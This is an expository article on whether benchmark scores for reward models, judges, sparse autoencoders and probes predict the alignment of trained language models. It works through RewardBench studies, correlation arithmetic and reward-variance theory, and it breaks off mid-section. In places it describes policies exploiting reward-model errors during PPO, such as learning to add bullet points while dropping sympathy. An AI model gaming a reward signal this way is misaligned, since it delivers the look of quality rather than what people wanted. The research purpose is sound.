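# When Good Scores on the Parts of an AI System Fail to Predict Its Alignment

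## What is being measured, and what it is meant to predict

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of its evidence comes from testing individual parts of a system, because testing the finished system is slow or expensive. A typical case is choosing a reward model, a model that reads an answer and gives it a score that estimates how much people would like it. Suppose a team wants to train a language model to give better answers and can download five reward models for free. Its budget covers only one training run, so it picks the reward model that scores highest on a public benchmark and trains with that.

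Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) write in *RewardBench 2* that a good benchmark should predict how a reward model performs in use, without the need to run the full experiments. They also warn that choosing the highest-scoring reward model will not guarantee a good model at the end of training.

The reward model in this example is a *component*, a part of an AI system, or of its training and oversight, that researchers can test separately. Its benchmark result is a *component metric*, a score for the component alone, usually on a fixed dataset. The *assembled system* is the complete trained and deployed system that the component contributes to, in this case the language model produced by the training run. The *outcome* is the assembled system's measured behavior that the component metric is meant to predict, such as how often people prefer the new model's answers to the old one's.

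A metric can measure one component accurately and still be a poor predictor of the whole system's alignment. For example, a reward model that orders 90% of benchmark pairs correctly may still produce a poorly aligned model when it is used in training.

### Reward models and RLHF

Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that helped turn text predictors into chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, because a pretrained model only continues the text it receives. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Developers still use RLHF on current models, alongside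 other methods such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

A component metric is possible here because the second and third steps are separate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists, among the benefits of this separation, that researchers can evaluate the reward model in isolation.

The preferences usually come in pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks one as better; the better answer then goes by the name "chosen" and the other "rejected". To get from these marks to a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

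P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of beating the other. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected). Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would not change the probabilities.

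In the third step the language model under training goes by the name *policy*, and it helps to think of it as a probability distribution over possible answers. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. A policy gradient algorithm, of which proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic example, then raises the probability of answers that scored above the policy's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Over many rounds the training tries to maximize

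average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To compute it, developers sample answers from the current policy and average the logarithm of the ratio of the current policy's probability for each answer to the starting policy's. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward is, in Lambert's phrase, "at best a proxy objective".

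The usual score for a reward model is *ranking accuracy*. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the RewardBench benchmark, in which each item consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets a win if the chosen answer scores higher. Random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench 2 mostly uses one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. In either format, a win by a hundredth of a point counts as much as a win by ten points.

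Developers care about the quality of the policy after RLHF. They can also use a reward model for *best-of-n sampling*, which requires no further training of the language model. The language model generates n answers to each prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The outcome is then the quality of the answers it keeps.

### Judges, sparse autoencoders and probes

A *judge* is a language model that developers prompt to grade an answer or to pick the better of two. The prompt contains grading instructions, the user's question and the candidate answers, and the output ends in a verdict such as "first", "second" or "tie". A judge needs no special training, although some developers train models for the job.

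According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), the original motive was to replace human annotation, and the usual score follows from that: the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that raw agreement of this kind makes no allowance for luck. Cohen's kappa is the standard correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

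Chance agreement is how often the judge and the annotators would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates regardless of the item. With 80% observed agreement and 50% chance agreement, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The outcome that agreement is meant to predict depends on how developers use the judge. If they use it to compare finished models, they want it to rank those models correctly. If they use its verdicts as preference data for training, they want a trained model that people actually find better, and agreement with annotators on answers from other sources is only indirect evidence of that.

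The other two components work on *activations*, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that might respond to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also respond to other concepts.

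A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a *latent*, and the hope is that each latent stands for one concept. The encoder converts the activation z into a list h of latent strengths, which is much longer than z but consists mostly of zeros. The decoder then adds up the dictionary items in those strengths to produce an approximation, ẑ. In the basic version, training minimizes

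‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is the sum of the latent strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Raising α leaves fewer latents active and makes the copy worse, so researchers normally compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. A common measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average activation.

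But people train an SAE to get a readable account of what the model is computing, or a way to steer it, rather than a copy of the activations, which they already have. *Steering* means changing a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Variance explained doesn't directly measure success at either goal. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it doesn't even account for how reconstruction errors affect the model's own performance. The true list of concepts inside a language model is unknown, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against it, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a field that relies on proxies instead. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that many researchers have defaulted to optimizing the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, despite its known limitations.

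A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read one chosen property from a model's activations. They collect texts with and without the property, run them through the model, save the activations and fit a set of weights. To classify a new text, a basic linear probe computes the weighted sum of each token's activation, averages over the tokens and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they add very little computation to what the language model already does.

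The usual score for a probe is classification accuracy on labelled examples, or else AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked positive example gets a higher probe score than a randomly picked negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It is similar to ranking accuracy and also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but a deployed probe needs one.

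For a probe that guards a deployed model, the outcome is how many harmful requests the system catches in real traffic and how many legitimate ones it holds up. This may also depend on the rest of the system. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes as a first filter that uses little compute and flags conversations for a monitor that uses more. In that arrangement, a false alarm uses some extra compute but doesn't block the user. Other researchers want a probe to show what a model relies on, or to supply a direction for steering. Accuracy is weaker evidence for these purposes because, as Belinkov stresses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a probe can find information that the model never uses.

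### Correlation and the choice of a winner

To check a component metric against an outcome, researchers measure both for each of several components and compute a correlation. Two kinds of correlation are common.

Pearson correlation uses the values themselves. For each component, we subtract the average metric from its metric and the average outcome from its outcome, then multiply the two differences. We add up these products and divide by the square root of (sum of squared metric differences × sum of squared outcome differences). The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

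Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of values. If the outcome always rises with the metric, but more slowly near the top, Spearman correlation is exactly 1 while Pearson correlation is lower. Ranks are arguably the more natural choice for someone who only wants to know which component is better, but they don't show how far apart first and second place are.

Here are five invented components, with both numbers on a scale from 0 to 100:

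| Component | Metric | Outcome | Rank by metric | Rank by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 58 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 50 | 33 | 5 | 5 |

The average metric is 70 and the average outcome is 52. The products of the deviations from these averages add up to 690, and the squared deviations add up to 1,000 for the metric and 654 for the outcome, so the Pearson correlation is 690 / √(1,000 × 654), or about 0.85. When no ranks tie, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks in each pair and n is the number of pairs. The differences here are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

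A team that trusts the metric picks A, which comes third, even though most people would find these numbers encouraging. The Pearson figure is close to the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found between their benchmark and best-of-n results. The metric still has some value, since A yields 58 and a random pick would yield 52 on average. But B would have yielded 64, so the team gets only half of the available gain over a random pick.

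This is because the correlation comes mostly from D and E, which score badly on both measures. Without them, the Pearson correlation among A, B and C is −0.33 and the Spearman correlation is −0.50. Three points would prove nothing in a real study, and the arithmetic is only meant to show where the 0.85 came from. A team choosing a reward model has often already discarded candidates like D and E and is choosing among ones that all look good. A correlation over a wide range of components can accurately summarize that range and still be of little use for this decision. For the same reason, two studies of one metric can report very different correlations just because one included more weak components.

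A correlation also doesn't explain why A's results were disappointing. Perhaps the benchmark's prompts differed from those in training, in which case new test data might fix the metric. Perhaps A really does rank answers better than B, but the training run needed something other than good ranking, in which case more test data of the same kind would not help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes whether accuracy on a static benchmark leads to better downstream results as a fundamental question in reward modeling. The same question arises for judges, sparse autoencoders and probes. When does a good score on a part predict good results for the whole system, and what goes wrong when it doesn't?

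## How well reward model accuracy predicts the trained policy

To test whether ranking accuracy predicts a good policy, researchers train one policy with each of several reward models, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the more accurate reward models produced the better policies. Measuring accuracy was supposed to replace this experiment. Each data point requires a training run, so these studies are small, and most compare between six and twenty policies.

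Ranking accuracy is the share of test items for which the reward model scores the chosen answer highest. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or compressing them into a narrow range without changing their order, would not affect it.

### The 2024 experiments

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built their own reward models so that they could control how wrong each one was. They trained ten of them from Meta's Llama 3 8B on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels each time. Nobody can query human preferences as often as such an experiment requires, so one of the ten stood in for them as the *ground truth reward*, the reward that training is really meant to raise. The other nine then served as imperfect copies of it. Giving each of the ten a turn as ground truth produced 90 combinations, and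 for each one they calculated

share of possible gain = [R(trained policy) − R(starting policy)] / [R(ideal policy) − R(starting policy)]

Here R is the average ground truth reward, and the ideal policy is the one trained directly on the ground truth. A value of 1 means that the policy trained on the imperfect reward model has the same R as the ideal policy.

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 (Spearman) under best-of-n sampling and at 0.61 under PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. To measure how well accuracy identifies the single best reward model, Wen and colleagues also recorded how the policy from the most accurate one ranked, and averaged 1/rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The average was 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO. A random pick from nine reward models would average about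 0.31, so choosing by accuracy was better than chance but often missed the best reward model.

This setup favors accuracy as a predictor. The ten reward models share a base model and differ only in random label noise, whereas reward models from different teams also differ in their training data and systematic biases. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten policies, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests.

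Wen and colleagues then looked for a better way to measure accuracy. Accuracy measured on five answers per prompt, which allow ten comparisons, had a correlation of 0.67 with the PPO result, against 0.64 for a single pair. Using a rank correlation over the five answers instead of accuracy raised this to 0.69. These gains are small compared with the variation between repeated samples, but best-of-n showed gains too. When the total number of answers in the test set was fixed, adding answers per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. However, people need many pairwise comparisons to rank five answers. On an equal annotation budget, extra answers per prompt still helped predict best-of-n results but did not significantly help predict PPO results.

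In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to evaluate the trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available chatbot model, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer was labeled "chosen" and one from a random place in the ranking was labeled "rejected". They then trained the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reinforcement learning loop and raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. They put the nine resulting policies, along with three models without this training for comparison, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots side by side, and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

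The policies were rated between 1172 and 1216. This spread is modest, since a 44-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning about 56% of the votes in a direct comparison. The original chatbot, with no further training, scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored lower than that, though by less than the margin of error. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, had the lowest rating.

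Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these ratings better than any other metric Frick and colleagues tried, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to about 0.80 when they gave most weight to the prompt categories in which a reward model did worst. They suggest that the language model can exploit any weak domain during training. But 0.80 is the highest of dozens of correlations computed on the same nine policies, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the metric predicts the ratings.

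Another metric measured how accurately a reward model ranked 20 well-known chatbots overall, and it predicted almost nothing about the trained policy. Frick and colleagues attribute this to averaging over whole models, which discards the reward model's behavior on individual pairs of answers. The training data makes that explanation plausible. All 16 answers to a prompt came from one chatbot, so the reward model had to distinguish between answers from the same chatbot, and being able to rank different chatbots doesn't help with that.

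RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. This is less damning than it seems, because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that already scored well on RewardBench, so the correlation covers only a narrow range at the top. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agree less closely for other teams' reward models than for their own, which they see as a possible sign of such tuning.

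### Whether moderate accuracy is better

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) claims that too much reward model accuracy harms the trained policy. The researchers trained reward models for the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, and saved them at many stages of training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They used these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO. On all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

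It is risky to generalize from this result because the experiment used one dataset and one reward model architecture, and all three T5 models have under a billion parameters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A more serious problem is that they graded the policies with three further reward models, whose accuracies (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) were each less than one percentage point above that of the best corresponding reward model under test. A grader that gets three in ten relevance judgments wrong can easily rank two similar policies in the wrong order.

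Accuracy also rose with the number of training steps in this design, so anything else that changes as a reward model trains, such as the spread of its scores, could be responsible. Noise in the results could also make moderate accuracy look best. Only one reward model can be the most accurate, while many are in the middle, so the best policy would usually come from a reward model in the middle even if accuracy made no difference.

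A weaker version of the claim is better supported: beyond some point, making the reward model more accurate stops improving the trained policy. Malik and colleagues found this in their PPO experiments.

### RewardBench 2 and the lineage of the reward model

The 0.87 correlation comes from Malik and colleagues' best-of-n test. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet put through preference training, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following. For each prompt, they then kept the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest.

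Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak language model. They also tried stronger ones, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that it made little difference which one the reward model selected. The 0.87 therefore applies to a setting where there is a lot to gain from choosing well.

They also trained the same starting model with PPO, using 17 reward models, and kept the best checkpoint for each. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The table groups their results. The best-of-16 column averages a different set of tasks, so its numbers can be compared only with each other.

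| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
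| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the top row, the benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the PPO results differ by only 1.2. A reward model that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than one that scored 68.7. Once a reward model was decent, a higher score did not visibly improve the policy. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and colleagues saw the same leveling off in earlier PPO experiments.

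The bottom row contains the three reward models with the highest benchmark scores. They also gave the three best results under best-of-n. Under PPO, however, the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting model, and the policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model finished at 54.5. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tulu model. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training.

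The positive correlation between benchmark score and PPO result comes from the weakest reward models, as in the earlier example with five invented components. The Pearson correlation is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three that learned from flipped labels. For the remaining 14, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-n results is 0.66.

Three reward models are little evidence for a general rule about lineage, though the gap persisted when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty. They considered only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so the size of the effect across more distant model families is unknown. The cause is also unclear. In a separate test, reward models slightly favored text from their own base model's family, but Malik and colleagues didn't show that this preference caused the poor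 PPO results.

Switching to another general benchmark would not have helped, because the three Llama-based reward models score at or near the top on the original RewardBench, the human preference and correctness tests from Frick and colleagues, and RM-Bench.

### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model in almost the same way as an accuracy test does. The reward model scores several finished answers, and only their order affects which one the system keeps. The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues similarly used the scores only to label answers as chosen or rejected. PPO uses the scores themselves. It reinforces an answer far above the average more strongly than one slightly above it, so two reward models with identical rankings can train quite different policies. PPO training therefore also depends on the spread of the scores and the kind of error a reward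 model makes, and accuracy measures neither.

The answers themselves also stay the same under best-of-n. The language model doesn't change, so the reward model only ever judges the kind of text that this model already writes. Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to some strange answer that the language model writes once in 100,000 attempts. With best-of-16, users will see that answer at most 16 times in 100,000, however high its score is. PPO has no such ceiling. If the answer turns up during training, PPO raises its probability, which makes it turn up more often, and over many rounds it can become the usual answer. An error that hardly ever mattered on the benchmark can then determine the outcome. (This is one route to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the ground truth reward falls.)

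PPO and best-of-n sampling distribute probability differently, even when they move a similar distance from the starting model. Best-of-n can multiply the chance of any given answer by at most n, while PPO can concentrate its whole shift on a few answers. The KL divergence of best-of-n is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 2.5 for 32. Frick and colleagues point out that sampling 32 answers produces a shift of similar size to PPO.

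Wen and colleagues found some direct evidence that best-of-n and PPO depend on different parts of the quality range. They sorted answers by ground truth reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The pairs most useful for predicting best-of-n results compared a middling answer with a poor one, while the best pairs for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one. They attribute this to PPO pushing the policy harder, which moves its answers up the ranking and makes the reward model's ability to judge good answers more important. A benchmark full of obviously bad rejected answers would not test that ability.

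PPO also trains one set of weights on different kinds of prompt, while best-of-n selects a response to each prompt separately. A reward model's accuracy on mathematics correlated with the result on mathematics at 0.61 under best-of-n but 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suspect that the prompt types influence each other under PPO, since every update changes the weights used for all of them. Learning rates, the choice of checkpoint and chance add further variation unrelated to the reward model.

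Developers have still used best-of-n as the only check on new benchmarks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *PRMB*, a benchmark of about 13,900 prompts for reward models that judge simulated counseling sessions. They report that benchmark scores correlate positively with the quality of the resulting dialogue, but they tested this only with best-of-n, even though they mention reinforcement learning of counseling agents as a use for such reward models. Given the RewardBench 2 results, this correlation is weak support for using *PRMB* to choose a reward model for training.

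### Newer benchmarks

Some later studies did train policies, and found that a benchmark's content can matter a lot. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method related to PPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the resulting policies. Accuracy on CARE, the study's own benchmark for cultural awareness, explained more than 60%, a correlation of at least 0.77. So accuracy can predict the result of reinforcement learning reasonably well, at least when the test questions resemble what the policy is supposed to get better at.

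Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found that two reward models with almost the same accuracy produced very different policies, a failure that better questions might not fix. Both were generative reward models, which write out an assessment of two answers before giving a verdict. On three benchmarks, RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%, and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%. Lai and colleagues used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests.

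They attribute this to RRM-32B often reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a cold, clinical one. But its written assessment bases that preference on the answer's bullet points. This mistake doesn't lower the model's benchmark score, because the bullet points happen to be in the better answer, but a policy trained with the model can learn to add bullet points and leave out the sympathy.

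Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark item, then checked whether the reward model's explanation named the same deciding factor. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. A stricter score, which counted only items with both a correct verdict and a matching explanation, correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy correlated with it at only 0.22 to 0.38.

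The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the comparison covers only about seven reward models and the collapsed run has a large effect on the result. The models' accuracy on one of the benchmarks also ranged only from 73% to 76%. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Two of those six had also been trained with rewards for matching explanations. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to most of the policies, but it did not predict the collapse, which is the case a team would most want to know about in advance.

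### How one ranking scores both 0.93 and 0.37

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognize the answer that suits a particular user. To check whether accuracy on this test predicts the quality of the trained policy, it used six reward models and a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For PPO, it reports a correlation of 0.93 by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) and 0.37 by Spearman. Both numbers compare the same two rankings of the reward models, one by accuracy and one by policy score. The accuracies and policy scores shown here are averaged over the benchmark's three subject areas.

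| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Policy score after PPO | Rank by policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 2 | 0.142 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 3 | 0.165 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 4 | 0.093 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 5 | 0.077 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 0.329 | 2 |

The benchmark gave its highest score to the reward model that produced the best policy. It also ranked InternLM2-1.8B last by a wide margin, although that reward model produced a policy almost as good as the best one. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so the small difference between the policies doesn't reduce the penalty for this error. The squared rank differences add up to 22, which gives a correlation of 1 − (6 × 22)/210 = 0.37.

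NDCG comes from research on search engines, where the first result matters far more than the sixth. Each reward model gets a gain that depends on its true rank, in this case 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 from best to worst. We go down the benchmark's ranking, divide each gain by log₂(position + 1), and add up the results. The benchmark's order gives

63/1 + 7/1.58 + 15/2 + 3/2.32 + 1/2.58 + 31/2.81 ≈ 87.6

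and the perfect order would give 94.6, so the NDCG is 87.6/94.6 = 0.93. First place alone supplies 63 of those 87.6 points.

Even bad rankings also get an NDCG well above zero. With six items and these gains, a random order averages about 0.70, and the reverse of the true order scores 0.50. Two other benchmarks in the comparison scored 0.66 and 0.70, so they did no better than chance. A benchmark that gets first place right and orders the other five at random averages 0.94, so the 0.93 reflects one correct pick and the order of the other five adds nothing to it.

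A measure that emphasizes first place isn't unreasonable, since a team wants to find the best reward model. But a random guess would pick the best of six one time in six. *Personalized RewardBench* defends the rankings by noting that each accuracy is based on around a thousand test pairs per subject area. That many pairs makes each accuracy fairly precise, but it can't make up for having only six policies.

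The PPO runs look unstable. The starting policy scored 0.136, and training with two of the six reward models lowered that score. One policy scored 0.36 in one subject area and 0.02 in another. The training used no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. The best-of-n results from the same six reward models were much steadier and all beat the starting policy, but their Spearman correlation with reward model accuracy was 0.26, slightly lower than for PPO. This goes against the pattern in the larger studies, though with six reward models it could easily be chance.

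### The case for measuring accuracy anyway

Malik and colleagues call accuracy "a prerequisite for strong training with RLHF" and say that it isn't sufficient. Their runs support the first claim. All three reward models with scores below 45 produced worse policies than any of the nine matched ones above that level, and the worst lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Running the benchmark on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes, so it is a quick way to avoid wasting a training run on a bad reward model.

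Accuracy has also predicted better than most of the alternatives. It was the best predictor in the human vote experiment, and for a team that plans to use best-of-n sampling, the correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models is strong evidence that a good accuracy score is useful. The explanation check from Lai and colleagues may be better, but it works only for reward models that write explanations.

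For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend using the top reward model's training data and settings to train a reward model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the top model. This should avoid the large losses in the bottom row of their table, but there is less reason to expect a further gain. Among the nine matched reward models, the two that scored highest on the benchmark used the best-scoring recipe, which combines both preference datasets. Their policies finished at 59.8 and 60.4. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that trained on only one of those datasets and scored 55.6 on the benchmark.

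## Why correct ranking is not enough for training

The spread of a reward model's scores, which accuracy ignores, affects how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, even when it ranks all possible answers correctly.

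They measure the spread of the scores by *reward variance*. Take one prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes output y, r(y) the score of that output, and r̄ the policy's average score. Then

reward variance = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − r̄]²

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two outputs drawn at random from the policy. An output that the policy almost never writes usually adds very little, because its probability multiplies its term. Two policies can therefore give the same reward model very different variances.

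### A perfect ranking with almost no signal

Suppose a policy can give only four answers to a prompt. Two invented reward models, Narrow and Wide, score them as follows.

| Answer | Probability (approximate) | Ground truth reward | Narrow's score | Wide's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| D | 0.000001 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

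Narrow orders all six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Wide puts A above B, which leaves it with five correct pairs out of six, or 83%. The policy's average score is 0.987 under Narrow and 0.05 under Wide, and the variances are

Narrow: 0.5 × 0.007² + 0.3 × 0.003² + 0.2 × 0.013² + 0.000001 × 1.987² ≈ 0.000065

Wide: 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.55² + 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.000001 × 1.05² ≈ 0.27

Wide's variance is about 4,200 times as large as Narrow's. Narrow separates D from the other answers by almost two points, and three of its six correct pairs involve D. But the policy writes D once in a million attempts, so D will probably never come up in training.

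The best answer, C, scores 0.95 above the policy's average under Wide but only 0.013 above it under Narrow, so policy gradient reinforces C much more strongly under Wide. Training with Wide also mistakenly makes B less likely, but the policy loses less from this than it gains from C.

With a KL penalty of strength β, longer training would not fix the problem with Narrow. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). With β = 0.05, the optimal policy under Narrow writes C only 26% of the time, and its average ground truth reward is 0.41, up from 0.35 at the start. Under Wide, the optimal policy writes C almost every time, and its average reaches 1.00.

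Best-of-n sampling reverses the result. For n = 4, the average ground truth reward is 0.76 with Narrow and 0.59 with Wide. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

Developers use the link between variance and learning to choose training prompts. If all of a policy's attempts at a prompt get the same reward, the rewards give no information about which attempt was better. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy almost always or almost never solves, and others that sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. *MMR1* (2025) supports this approach by proving that, for a basic policy gradient algorithm, the guaranteed improvement from an update grows in proportion to the prompt's reward variance.

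### How slow training has to be

The theorem from Razin and colleagues sets a minimum training time. Choose any amount by which the average reward should rise. The time this takes is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average covers the training prompts and uses the policy as it is at the start. The constant depends on the desired gain, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an output, and how strongly the network's weights affect its predictions. The bound holds for the ground truth reward as well as for the reward used in training.

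Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. If the variances of Narrow and Wide were typical of all training prompts, the minimum would be about 16 times longer with Narrow than with Wide. Actual training can take much longer than the minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

The proof starts from an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient small. A gradient that is small at the start could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, which keeps the gradient small for a while. They assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples.

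A second theorem uses a simpler kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each possible output. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good output and puts nearly all the others in the wrong order. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training, so the theorem doesn't mean that accuracy is bad for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with successive checkpoints of one reward model, and also found that the most accurate checkpoint need not be the best one to train with.

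Multiplying every score by a number c multiplies the variance by c², but when Razin and colleagues tried this, their results showed the same trends. When the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise too. They also used the Adam optimizer, which adapts its steps to the size of the gradient and so cancels much of the effect of rescaling.

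### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, served as the ground truth and labeled the preference pairs used to train five other reward models. The share of training prompts that came with pairs of Pythia's own outputs ranged from 100% to none across the five. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models.

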